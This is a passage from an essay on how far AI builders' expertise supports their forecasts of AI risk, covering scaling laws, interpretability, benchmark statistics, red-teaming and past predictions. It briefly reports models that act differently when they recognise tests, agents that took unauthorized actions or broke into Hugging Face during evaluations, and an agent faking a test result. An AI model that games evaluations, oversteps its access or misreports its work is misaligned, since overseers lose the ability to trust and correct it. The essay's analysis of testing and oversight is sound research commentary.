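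Forecasters usually want to know what a model will be able to do, and its loss is a poor guide to that. The loss is an average over every token in a huge amount of text, while a particular skill may depend on very few of them. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably with falling loss on only 18 of them (39%). On the others it got worse, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, showed no trend or was too noisy to extrapolate. Small differences in setup, such as the number of answer choices, also mattered, and one test of common sense gave an irregular curve in one research group's setup and a clean one in another's.

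Lourie and colleagues relied on two existing projects, and they accept that better methods may make abilities easier to predict, which has already begun to happen. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network trained to predict how other models' scores will develop. Its average error across 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard formula. Researchers can get better at predicting how models will behave without learning why, since the predictor is also a network that nobody fully understands. The predictor also works only for tasks that people can already score, and no one has scores for "can take over a research lab" from small models to large ones.

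This limits what builders can infer from their scaling experiments. A team that has fitted a good curve can predict its next model's loss with some authority. If the same team predicts whether the model will be able to design a pathogen, it is making a kind of prediction that failed on most of the tasks Lourie and colleagues examined.

### Looking inside

Dario Amodei wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025) that outsiders are often alarmed to learn that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work". Amodei runs Anthropic, so he is admitting this despite having strong commercial reasons to sound in control. He repeats his cofounder Chris Olah's description of these systems as grown more than built, meaning that developers choose the conditions under which a system develops but not the details of what results.

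Amodei also calls this lack of understanding essentially unprecedented in the history of technology. That seems too strong if he means the lack of a general theory, since steam engineers worked without one for a century. The claim is more plausible if he means not knowing what the individual parts do, because Watt could explain what every valve in an engine was for, and nobody can do that with the parameters of a language model.

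Interpretability researchers try to understand how AI systems work inside. They look for features, which are patterns of activity in a network that match ideas people can recognize, and for circuits, which are chains of features that carry out a step of reasoning. When one of Anthropic's models answered a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, researchers could see a feature for Dallas activate one for Texas, which then helped activate one for Austin. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in a medium-sized model, but he thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts.

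Anthropic aimed to use interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. Amodei expected a dependable "MRI for AI" within five to ten years, but worried that extremely powerful AI could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, before such a tool was ready. A year later, in April 2026, Simon and colleagues described the field as still "largely a qualitative science" that relies more on human judgment than on mathematical laws. Researchers had not agreed on a formal definition of a feature. Some still hoped to explain completely how networks work, while others had settled for tools that fix particular problems.

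### What follows for reassurance and for warnings

Builders who say that AI won't escape human control might be relying on tests, on experience with earlier systems or on an understanding of what happens inside the network. They have little of that understanding for today's models. Amodei accepts that, as a result, developers can't predict harmful behavior they didn't intend and so struggle to rule it out. A builder's reassurance isn't evidence of safety if the builder can't tell a safe network from a dangerous one. Tests can distinguish some dangerous networks from safe ones, but they are weakest on rare failures.

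Confident predictions of disaster have the same weakness. Whether training will produce a system that deceives people and seeks power depends on which parameters gradient descent finds, and no one can work that out in advance. Amodei wrote that the opacity of the models makes it hard to find definitive evidence of such dangers, which left him with "vague theoretical arguments" that some people find thoroughly compelling and others laughable. He could sympathize with both reactions. A safety researcher who puts the chance of catastrophe at 99% and an engineer who puts it at 0.1% both need to know a great deal about how future networks will turn out.

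Not knowing how a system works doesn't make every outcome equally likely, so it isn't a reason to put the risk at 50%. Someone who had put it at 10% should stay near 10%, unless that estimate relied on someone's claim to understand the networks. It also isn't a reason to do nothing until the dispute is over, just as a town can sensibly keep a boiler away from a school before anyone has shown that it will burst.

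Because builders don't understand why their networks work, they have less private knowledge to add on where AI is heading than their skill suggests. That doesn't give philosophers or economists more authority, since they understand the networks no better. Better interpretability could give builders more of that knowledge. In one experiment that Amodei describes, a team deliberately planted a flaw in a model and challenged other teams to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools, but they knew there was a flaw to find. If the tools come to work as well on flaws that nobody planted, builders will be able to base their reassurances on what is inside the model, and people will have a much better reason to believe them.

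## Does benchmark work prepare people to reason about worst cases?

Builders can't yet look inside a model to see whether it is safe, so they rely mainly on tests. Most of them learned to test from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark is good for finding out which of two models does better on average. But catastrophic risk depends on the worst things a model might do, and skill at measuring average performance may not help much with assessing those.

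### Why shared tests worked so well

In the 1960s John Pierce, an engineer at Bell Labs, reviewed American research on machine translation. He thought its theories impressed people without producing good translations, and his criticism stopped nearly all of this research for decades.

It recovered in the 1980s in a form that Pierce might have accepted. Researchers at IBM trained statistical programs on the records of the Canadian parliament, which exist in English and French. DARPA, the US military's research agency, then turned translation into a contest. Every team got the same training data and submitted a program, and a referee scored the programs automatically on test data the teams had never seen. The linguist Mark Liberman calls this the common task framework.

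A team couldn't win such a contest with an attractive theory, because only the score counted. Newcomers could start from the shared data and try to beat last year's winner. Liberman noticed that most progress came from many small improvements, and that error rates fell by a fairly constant percentage each year until they approached a floor. An error rate of 30% that falls by a tenth each year reaches about 10% in a decade. Machine learning first succeeded largely in the fields that held these contests, such as speech recognition and translation.

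Builders who learned their field through benchmarks know better than many commentators on AI how often a convincing idea fails when someone measures it. But a winning score doesn't guarantee a useful product. Netflix paid a million dollars to the team that best predicted its customers' film ratings, and never put the winning algorithm into service.

### Averages and attackers

Most benchmark scores are averages in which every question counts equally. A model that gets 96% of questions right ranks above one that gets 95%, even if its mistakes include telling someone to mix bleach with ammonia. A team that wants a higher score will work on common mistakes first, because fixing them gains the most points.

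Security engineers have to assume that an attacker chooses the question. If a model refuses 99.9% of dangerous requests, an attacker who tries 3,000 unrelated wordings has a 95% chance of getting at least one answer. Real attackers should do better, since they can learn from each refusal.

Averages can also mislead people about backup systems. Suppose a model refuses 99% of dangerous requests, and a separate filter blocks 99% of the dangerous answers that would otherwise get out. Multiplying the two failure rates gives one failure in 10,000, but only if the safeguards fail independently. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, recommends a more cautious rule unless someone has shown that they do:

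*chance that both safeguards fail ≤ the smaller of their two failure rates*

Here that means up to one failure in 100, which would happen if every wording that fooled the model also fooled the filter. You can't tell from the separate scores which figure is closer to the truth, and an attacker will look for wordings that fool both.

### What a clean result rules out

Suppose a model passes *n* independent tests without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which that chance drops to 5%:

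*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n*

After 10,000 tests without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.03%. At that rate, a billion uses would produce about 300,000 failures. The true number could be zero, but the tests can't rule out the higher figure. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that engineers would need about three billion clean runs to show by testing alone that a program fails at most once in a billion runs.

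Safety benchmarks are far smaller than that. Kaur (2026) examined eight widely used sets of test prompts in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, and the largest had 2,100. AdvBench, one of the best known, has 520. If a model produces something harmful on one prompt in 100, a test with 520 prompts will almost certainly catch it, but if the rate is one in 1,000, the test will miss it 59% of the time.

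Kaur measures the evidence in a test result with a likelihood ratio, which also determines how much a builder's opinion should change a listener's mind. Suppose you think a model is equally likely to have the failure rate in the first column or half that rate. The other columns, calculated from Kaur's formulas, show how likely the higher rate is after 520 tests.

| Higher failure rate | After no failures | After one failure |
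|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 7% | 13% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 44% | 61% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 49% | 66% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 50% | 67% |

In the top row, even a result with one failure is reassuring, because a model with the higher failure rate would fail about five times. In the bottom row, a clean result is almost no evidence of safety, but a single failure still matters. An engineer who has worked mostly on common failures has good reason to be reassured by clean results, but that instinct is badly wrong for rare failures.

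These figures also assume that the tests are independent, but benchmark writers often produce many versions of the same few prompts. If each prompt has 25 versions and the answers are modestly correlated, 520 prompts count as only about 150 independent ones under Kaur's correction. This raises the upper bound after a clean result from about 0.6% to 2%.

### When conditions change

The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, shows how a test can mislead engineers even when they run it many times. Before the Comet carried passengers, engineers repeatedly pressurized a section of its cabin to imitate thousands of flights, and the section held. In 1954 two Comets broke up in the air after far fewer flights. The engineers had earlier put the test section under much higher pressure than it would meet in service, which strengthened the metal around its weak points, so the section's endurance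 did not show how long the passenger aircraft would last.

The 3/*n* rule also applies only to the conditions that the tests sampled. A lack of failures in those tests puts no bound on the failure rate under other conditions, unless there is some reason to think the conditions are alike. Kaur compared two popular benchmarks with 9,089 questions that people had typed into chatbots. Prompts within the benchmarks were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real questions. This difference may not matter much, since the benchmarks are supposed to imitate deliberate attacks, but Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

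A model may also behave differently when it recognizes a test, which can make it look safer or less safe than it is in real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) found that 12 models could distinguish tests from real use with scores of 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found that six models did worse in OpenAI's safety tests than in comparable real situations.

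The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives reliance on outdated information as an example of a problem that may show up only in real use. It also notes that systematic tests of AI agents' reliability are still limited and unstandardized.

Statisticians can estimate how much a set of tests has missed. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) describes a method based on the number of failure types that testers have seen exactly once. If 3,000 sessions contain 30 types of failure that appeared only once, about 1% of further sessions will probably contain a type that nobody has seen. This improves on counting known failures, but it assumes that future sessions resemble past ones. The researchers checked the method by repeatedly drawing sessions from one fixed collection of 4,961, which guaranteed that the assumption held.

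### What researchers write about harm

The field's papers reflect the habits of benchmark research. For *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2022), Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues read 100 of the most cited papers from the NeurIPS and ICML conferences in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019, and recorded what each one presented as valuable.

| What the researchers looked for | Share of papers |
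|---|---|
| Presents performance as a value | 96% |
| Explains how the project connects to a need in society | 15% |
| Discusses possible negative effects | 1% |
| Contains no reference to possible negative effects | 98% |

The remaining 1% is a paper that mentioned the possibility of harm without discussing it. Pairs of annotators agreed only moderately on what counts as a value. They agreed much better on whether a paper discussed harm, so the figures on harm, which are the most striking, are also among the more reliable.

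The study is weaker evidence about how builders think. Authors have little space in a conference paper and use it to persuade reviewers, so someone who worries about misuse every day might still leave it out. Some of the papers were also written when machine learning could do much less damage. And "negative effects" include unfairness and loss of privacy, which a researcher could discuss at length without considering a catastrophe. The safest conclusion is that people could become highly influential in machine learning without showing any skill at thinking about harm. That fits Field's finding that most of the AI researchers he surveyed had either never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard of it.

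NeurIPS now has a checklist that asks authors whether they discuss both positive and negative effects on society. According to *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022), researchers often kept such statements vague or left out the harms. The checklist question can also require little of authors. *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* (November 2026), which compares ways of choosing models that predict the time until an event such as a death, states that the work has no obvious or direct link to harm. But the checklist asks specifically about harm from incorrect results, which is easy to imagine if a hospital relies on such a prediction.

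*MLE Agents* (2026), a paper about AI agents that do machine learning engineering, was more candid. It answered "No", explaining that it had discussed the benefits but not yet the risks in comparable detail. It then named several of those risks, including unsafe changes to models, so the team could think of things that might go wrong even though it had worked through the benefits more thoroughly. Two papers are too few to show how common this is.

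### The case for measuring and iterating

Builders have a good reply, which is that a worry nobody can test may be just another impressive idea. Pierce complained that people in machine translation had preferred impressive ideas to results, and measurement fixed this. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) applies the same standard to the company's own safety work: "We cannot claim progress in alignment without being able to measure it."

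There is also no limit to the ways people can imagine a system failing, and no test result will prove that a list of them is complete. A team that had to address every imagined failure before releasing a model would never release anything. It would also have no way to decide which failures to work on, so it might spend a year on a fanciful danger and miss an ordinary one.

Builders can also point out that aviation became safe through experience. After the Comet crashes, investigators repeatedly pressurized a whole fuselage in a tank of water until it split. The test showed them the cause, and engineers designed later jets to resist it. Decades of crashes, investigations and repairs made flying far safer than anyone could have made it by thinking about worst cases in 1950.

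Real use can even reveal failures too rare to show up in tests. A failure that happens once in a million uses will almost certainly not appear in 10,000 tests, but it will happen about 1,000 times in a billion uses. If users report it, engineers can fix it.

This process has worked in AI. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, from December 2025, describes how long the institute's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules. The time rose about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. Every system they tested still had some weakness that a determined attacker could exploit, but longer attacks are also more expensive.

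The institute has also had to learn from its own mistakes. AISI (2026) reported that models took unauthorized actions against real people who had nothing to do with its cybersecurity tests during those tests in July. No one was harmed. The institute responded much as air crash investigators do. It published an account of the incident, improved its security and monitoring, and investigated why the models had acted as they did.

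### Where iteration stops working

The reply is right that safety claims need evidence, but worst-case reasoning doesn't mean treating every scenario as equally serious. A security engineer who suspects a weakness tests that suspicion by trying to exploit it. A successful attack that other people can repeat is as measurable as any benchmark score.

The aviation argument works for failures that people notice and can recover from. The Comet crashes were terrible for the people on board and their families, but other people could still investigate the cause. A permanent loss of human control over AI would leave nobody able to fix the next version. If one of the 1,000 rare failures in a billion uses helps someone start a pandemic, reports on the other 999 won't undo the harm.

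Hidden failures are a problem even when they are recoverable. An airline soon learns that a plane has crashed, but a company may never learn that an AI agent left a subtle flaw in its software, or may learn only after engineers have built much more on top of it. Lessons from one version of a model also have to carry over to the next. Mechanics can learn about an aircraft over thousands of flights, whereas AI companies replace their models within months. A clean record for the old model is at best indirect evidence about the new one.

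*OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* (Moon, 2026) reports that OpenAI doesn't believe the industry has solved its problems well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". This admission is notable because the company's business depends on releasing better models.

Aviation also relied on analysis as well as iteration. Regulators expect a failure that would destroy an airliner to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours, and they expect manufacturers to show this before passengers board. No one can fly the three billion test hours needed to show it directly, so engineers work out how each part could fail, what would happen next, and whether a backup would fail for the same reason.

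Software engineers can sometimes do something similar. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* describes proving that a program works on almost all inputs and testing it only on the rest:

*overall failure rate = share of inputs without a proof × failure rate on those inputs*

If a proof covers all but one in a million inputs, a failure rate of one in 1,000 on the remaining inputs is low enough to meet the one-in-a-billion target. Showing this takes about 3,000 tests without a failure, instead of three billion. But nobody has a theory that would make such a proof possible for large neural networks, so AI developers can copy aviation's investigations much more easily than its calculations.

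### Worst-case methods inside the labs

Frontier labs do employ people to look for worst cases. In red-teaming, testers attack a model the way an enemy would, changing their approach after each attempt. This can be much more informative than a fixed benchmark. In an example with invented numbers, Kaur supposes that a skilled team would break a dangerous model 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time. If the team fails to break a model that seemed equally likely to be dangerous or acceptable, the chance that it is dangerous falls from 50% to 10%. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to provide as much evidence about a failure rate of one in 1,000.

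The comparison depends on the gap between the 90% and the 10%. If a team breaks every model 90% of the time, its failure to break this one is no evidence that the model is safe, even though the team's record may look more impressive. An expert who sends 100 prompts, each based on the last answer, has made only one attempt. To interpret a failed attack, a lab needs to try the same attack on a model it knows is dangerous. Labs routinely build such models, but Kaur found that they almost never publish how often the attacks succeed on them.

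Some labs also write safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step. The practice came from industries such as nuclear power. Developers must state their assumptions, such as that two safeguards won't fail together, so that critics can challenge them. But Li and colleagues note that tests supply most of the evidence for safety cases across the industry, so flaws in those tests weaken the safety cases too.

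Developers often publish too little for outsiders to judge them. In nine public documents on frontier models, Kaur found only one rate of harm given with the exact numbers of failures and tests. Anthropic reported that four of 328 prompts led the older Claude 2 to give a response that graders judged more harmful than a plain refusal. But it had sampled five responses to each prompt and didn't report how many were harmful, so a reader can't work out how often a user would get a harmful response.

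The timing of tests also matters. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only finished models couldn't have caught the behavior behind the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation, because that behavior arose much earlier in development. Apollo wants outside evaluators to work inside the labs with the same access as employees. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published in November by the research group Transluce, describes a six-week trial in which some Transluce staff will check how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception and similar behavior.

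Builders who do work such as red-teaming have practice at reasoning about worst cases, so their warnings and reassurances about how a model could fail should carry more weight than those of colleagues who mainly improve scores. But even a red-teamer's reassurance should count for little without some evidence that the same attacks would have exposed a dangerous model.

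## How long does hands-on expertise last when methods change?

Builders learn mostly from the systems they are working on. But AI's main methods have changed several times within a single career, and much of what builders knew about one method was of little use for the next.

### One job under changing methods

Sentiment classification, an old task in language research, means telling whether a text, such as a film review, is favorable. Builders who wrote rules by hand needed lists of approving and disapproving words, plus exceptions for phrases like "not bad". With statistical models, builders chose features, which are properties of the text for a program to count, such as pairs of neighboring words. An algorithm then calculated from labeled reviews how much weight to give each feature. With deep learning, the network learned its own features, and builders spent their time on its architecture,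 its training data and settings such as the learning rate. With a large language model, a builder types an instruction and gets an answer.

The two newest methods are for harder jobs. Builders use reinforcement learning to train a model to reason. They give it problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems, and adjust its parameters to make successful approaches more likely. They need to choose problems of the right difficulty and write checks that the model can't pass by cheating. Builders who run teams of agents have to divide a project among many copies of a model and decide which results a person should look at.

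| Skill | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Writing grammar rules by hand | Lost most of its value as statistical methods spread |
| Designing features for images | Lost most of its value within about two years of 2012 |
| Designing a separate model for each language task | Lost most of its value after GPT-3 and ChatGPT |
| Writing routine training code | Is losing value now that AI can write it |
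| Optimization, or adjusting parameters to reduce a model's error | Lasted, and builders still use a method from the 1980s |
| Experimental design, such as testing on data the model hasn't seen | Lasted |
| The economics of computing power, such as whether to pay for a bigger model or more data | Became more valuable |

People outside AI development also have the skills that lasted, or can learn them. Any good experimental scientist understands test design, and an economist can learn what computing power costs and what it makes possible. The knowledge that only builders have tends to be about particular methods, and it goes out of date when those methods do.

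### Computer vision in 2012

Computer vision researchers went through one of the fastest of these changes. Starting in 2010, an annual contest gave every team the same set of about 1.2 million pictures, sorted into 1,000 categories, from a collection called ImageNet. A program could make five guesses about each new picture and was marked wrong if none was right.

At first, the best teams designed their features by hand. A popular feature, SIFT, describes a small patch of a picture by the directions in which its brightness changes. Teams calculated many of these descriptions for each picture, combined them into a long list of numbers and trained a fairly simple classifier on the lists.

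In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, of the University of Toronto, entered a neural network now called AlexNet in the ImageNet image-recognition contest. In a prologue added later to their paper, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, they write that most vision researchers had assumed a network would never learn to recognize objects from labeled examples alone. The leading vision conference had rejected a paper by Yann LeCun and his collaborators on the grounds that it used neural networks and therefore gave no insight into how to design a vision system. This account comes from the contest's winners, but the results support them.

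AlexNet's error rate was 16.4%, or 15.3% with extra training pictures. The runner-up, a team from Tokyo that used hand-designed features, had 26.2%. The usual comparison of 26% with 15% is therefore slightly generous to the network. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) also lists how the losing groups did a year later, when most teams had switched to neural networks:

| Group | Error in 2012 | Error in 2013 |
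|---|---|---|
| University of Tokyo | 26.2% | 24.4% |
| University of Oxford | 27.0% | 15.2% |
| University of Amsterdam | 29.6% | 14.3% |

Oxford and Amsterdam cut their error rates by about half in one year. Their skill at designing features had lost most of its value, but they still knew how to handle a million pictures and find out why a program was failing. That knowledge didn't give them much of a lead over newcomers to the contest. Andrew Howard, a consultant working alone, beat both groups in 2013 with an error rate of 13.6%.

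The change did more harm to vision researchers' forecasts than to their ability to build things. A leading vision researcher would have been a good hire for a vision project in 2013, but would probably have been a bad person to ask two years earlier whether neural networks would win. The Toronto team, who had hands-on experience with the new method, forecast its near future well. They wrote that their results should improve simply with faster chips and more data. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives the winning error in 2015 as 3.57%, compared with about 5% for a trained person.

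Someone who followed the scores without knowing the methods might have been less surprised by AlexNet than the experts were. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* found that AlexNet was not more than ten years ahead of the earlier trend. The winning error rate had fallen by 2.4 percentage points between the first two contests, and at that pace AlexNet arrived about three years early. Two contests are weak evidence of a trend, but a forecast that was off by three years would still have been much more accurate than predicting that it would never happen.

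### Language research after GPT-3

Language researchers had more warning that their methods would change. Quanta Magazine (2025) interviewed 19 of them about the years after Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017. Thomas McCoy, now at Yale, recalled that his research team had considered transformers and dismissed them as "a flash in the pan". Ray Mooney, who directs an AI laboratory at the University of Texas, still thinks the transformer is conceptually the wrong model for language, but he hadn't realized what such a model could do with enough data. Nazneen Rajani, then Mooney's student, read the transformer paper in his reading group and thought it looked like a turning point.

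Sam Bowman, then at New York University, often had to check the results that people submitted to a benchmark's leaderboard. He noticed that more and more of the improvements came from "old or simple ideas scaled up". Most of his colleagues assumed that transformers wouldn't get much better without new breakthroughs, but Bowman began to think that scale mattered most. His work had taught him something important about where the field was going. This fits the view that builders know where AI is heading, though anyone could have studied the leaderboard scores.

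OpenAI released GPT-3 in June 2020. Chris Callison-Burch, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, got early access and tested it on the problems his recent doctoral students had worked on. He thought he could reproduce in a month what had taken a student five years. Christopher Potts of Stanford tried repeatedly to show his group that the model was a party trick, but had to admit that it wasn't.

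Two years later, most of the field still doubted that scale would be enough. Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP) in May and June 2022 for *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*. They analyzed 327 replies from people who had written at least two recent NLP papers, about 5% of those who qualified. Respondents said whether they agreed with each statement, then guessed how many of their colleagues would.

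| Statement | Agreed | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing techniques will be enough to solve practically any important problem in NLP | 17% | 47% |
| The field focuses too much on scale | 72% | 58% |
| The field focuses too much on benchmarks | 88% | 65% |
| The field should draw more on neighboring subjects | 82% | 53% |

The first row shows the largest error in the survey. Researchers thought belief in scaling was widespread, but fewer than one in five held it. Respondents who were "completely confident" in their guesses had the largest average error, though only 5% chose that answer. Someone who asked a language researcher in 2022 how many people in the field believed in scaling could easily have been given a figure 30 points too high. When builders report a consensus, they may be repeating the views of the loudest people, so a survey is a much better source.

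About half of the respondents also thought explicit linguistic structure, such as a diagram of a sentence's grammar, would be needed to solve some important problems. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Iz Beltagy, then at the Allen Institute for AI, told Quanta that many of the problems researchers were working on disappeared "in a day". A week after the release, attendees at one of the field's main conferences were asking whether that conference would be the last. Some doctoral students formed support groups.

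ChatGPT didn't strictly prove the skeptical 83% wrong. The statement was about "any important" problem, and OpenAI had also trained the model on people's judgments of its answers, which is more than scaling. But the skeptics had expected to need their expertise for much longer than they did. Potts, who used to work on sentiment classification, now regards such questions as peripheral.

### Sutton's bitter lesson

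Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, described this pattern a year before GPT-3. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) argues that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that use more computing power have won "by a large margin". In Sutton's account, researchers build their own knowledge of a subject into a system, which is satisfying and helps at first. Then progress levels off, and eventually someone overtakes them with a simpler method that relies on search or learning and far more computation.

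The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search. This dismayed most computer-chess researchers, who had tried to use human understanding of the game and objected that people didn't play chess by brute force. Go researchers had a similar experience 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained expert knowledge of words and the human vocal tract.

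Sutton's explanation is that research projects are short compared with the time it takes computing power to grow. Suppose a researcher finds a trick that makes a system as good as one with ten times the computing power, and that the power a dollar buys doubles every two years. Then:

*years until cheaper computing catches up = 2 × log₂(10) ≈ 6.6*

Computing power grows less than threefold during a three-year project, so the trick looks like a clear success. Over 20 years, computing power grows about a thousandfold. The trick would still be worth having if it helped large systems as much as small ones, but Sutton thinks such tricks tend to complicate a method and make it benefit less from extra computation.

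If that is right, greater skill doesn't stop specialists from overvaluing their methods. Frequent feedback usually improves builders' judgment, but here it misleads them, because every experiment within the project shows that their knowledge helps. They have also put years of work into that knowledge.

Sutton picks cases in which general methods won, and gives no rule for when they will win. Neural networks were a general method in the 1980s too, but the field had decided by then that they were a dead end, according to an MIT Technology Review profile of Hinton. Someone who bet on them in 1985 had to wait more than 25 years for AlexNet, which would have been most of a career. The winning systems also still relied on some human knowledge. AlexNet was designed on the assumption that nearby pixels are related, and its creators said such assumptions made the network much easier to train. Sutton's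 lesson is a good reason to doubt a specialist who says a simple method can never work, but it doesn't show which simple method will work next, or when.

### A consensus from 2025

Etzioni polled AAAI's fellows in 2016. In March 2025, AAAI published a report by a panel that included Etzioni, Brooks and Russell. In the survey for that report, 76% of respondents doubted that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI (AAAI 2025). Two-thirds of the respondents were academics.

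The panel also asked what share of the techniques in a system with human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning based on explicit rules and logic. Of those who answered, 61.8% said at least half. But only a little over half of the respondents chose to answer the questions about reasoning, and 79% of those said the topic was relevant to their own research. Sutton would expect such a group to overvalue symbolic methods, although its members may also know more about what reasoning requires.

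AI has become much better at reasoning since then. By October 2026 an Anthropic model had refuted the 3SUM hypothesis. Anyone who took the 76% to mean that AI was about to stall was wrong. TechSpot encouraged that reading by reporting the result alongside researchers' arguments that the returns on scaling were diminishing. The view held by the 61.8% also looks less plausible than it did. Those respondents could reply that a model which writes and runs ordinary programs is using symbolic methods, but few people in 2025 would have called such a model half symbolic.

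The 76% may still be right. They gave no date, and Hong's test of current models on real work suggests that they still fall short of AGI on demanding definitions. It's also unclear what "current approaches" covers. While the panel was at work, OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length by reinforcement learning. The progress since then is evidence against the majority if that training counts as a current approach, but if it counts as a new one, the progress is consistent with their view that scaling needed help.

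The headline figure also combines people who disagree with one another. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* presented the survey as a judgment on neural networks alone, but someone who expects AGI to come from a new kind of neural network would also have doubted that current approaches could achieve it.

LeCun and Sutton are dissenters of roughly that kind. LeCun left Meta in late 2025 to start a company that builds world models, which learn to predict how a situation will change. He argues that text contains too little information about the physical world. Sutton told Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025 that language models learn to imitate what people say and don't learn from the consequences of their own actions. He suspects they are another case of the bitter lesson, because they depend on human knowledge in the form of text.

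LeCun and Sutton are hard to dismiss as specialists attached to an old method. LeCun was working on neural networks when the vision conference turned them down, and Sutton's field supplied the method that now trains models to reason. Models that learn by trial and error on mathematics and code now partly answer Sutton's objection, though they start from human text. A proof about lists of numbers has almost no bearing on LeCun's objection, which is about the physical world. But both men are betting on the kind of system they have spent years developing, so Sutton's warning about specialists applies to them too. It applies equally to engineers who have spent their whole careers on language models and are sure those models will be enough.

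### When AI does the building

Builders' knowledge can now go out of date even if methods stay the same, because AI writes most of the code at the leading labs. An engineer there may describe an experiment, let an agent write and run it, then read a summary of the results.

Builders used to learn partly by doing this work themselves. The Hugging Face engineers who found the faulty random seed in SmolLM3 got practice at suspecting a problem when the loss graph looked normal. If an agent had found it, they would have learned about the seed but had less of that practice. New recruits might never develop the skill. MacKenzie and Spinardi expected the same in bomb design if the designers stopped training successors. Outsiders can't easily tell how far this has gone, and people still steer or contribute to most code changes at Google DeepMind.

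Builders still work closely with their systems in other ways. They choose which experiments to run, see results that outsiders don't, and find out when an agent's confident summary was wrong. They also spend their days watching agents carry out long tasks. This may be more relevant to catastrophic risk than knowing how to write a training program, because an engineer who catches an agent faking a test result learns something about whether people can supervise AI.

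Experience supervising AI agents sets builders apart less than experience building systems by hand did, because lawyers and accountants can supervise agents too. A lab engineer still has access to newer models and to records of how they were trained. But as AI does more of the building, the engineer's advantage comes less from skill and more from this access, which gives only a few months' lead.

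### Do veterans learn how shifts happen?

Someone who has lived through several changes of method might have learned something about how methods change. Callison-Burch didn't predict ChatGPT, but he felt prepared for it because he had already been through the shock of GPT-3. Hinton and other researchers who stayed with neural networks saw them disappoint in the 1980s and succeed in 2012 with much more data and computing power. They had good reason to conclude that a method can fail simply because people tried it on too small a scale. A younger builder who has seen only success with language models has no experience of a method that stalled for decades.

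Veterans have drawn different lessons from the same history. The AAAI report says the field learned to avoid speculating about the future after several "winters", when funding and interest collapsed after researchers had promised too much. In 2021, a year before ChatGPT, AI100's expert panel report *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms* concluded that the dominance of deep learning "may be coming to an end". Brooks, who has worked in AI for decades, answered Sutton within a week in *A Better Lesson*, which associates Sutton's view with newer entrants to the field, though Sutton is a veteran himself.

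They can disagree this much because a career contains only three or four changes of method, too few to provide much feedback. People also remember the veterans who held out for an unpopular method and were right, such as Hinton, and forget those whose method never worked. Rajani recognized the transformer's importance as a student, while Mooney, who had far more experience, did not. If a builder has worked through several shifts, that is therefore a reason to listen to their view of what could overturn today's methods, but only a weak reason to accept their estimate of when it will happen.

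## What did earlier builders predict, and what happened?

Builders see too few changes of method in one career to learn when the next will come. The field has a longer record, because builders have been putting dates on their predictions since the 1950s, and many of those dates have passed.

### Ten years from 1957

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell were among the first people to build AI programs. With the programmer J. C. Shaw, they had written one that proved theorems in logic. In November 1957 Simon gave a speech for them both at a banquet for operations researchers, and they published it as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes their four predictions for the next ten years.

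| Prediction for 1967 | What happened |
|---|---|
| A computer will be world chess champion, unless the rules bar it | IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 |
| A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | A program proved the Robbins conjecture, a problem in algebra, in 1996; an OpenAI model disproved the better-known unit distance conjecture in 2026 |
| A computer will write music that critics think has considerable aesthetic value | No agreed date |
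| Most theories in psychology will be computer programs or statements about them | Has not happened |

It is hard to say when the second prediction came true because people disagree about which theorems count as important. The unit distance conjecture surely does, since Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) calls it a famous 80-year-old problem. Simon and Newell were right about what computers would eventually do in chess and mathematics, but chess took four times as long as they predicted, and the theorem took four to seven times as long.

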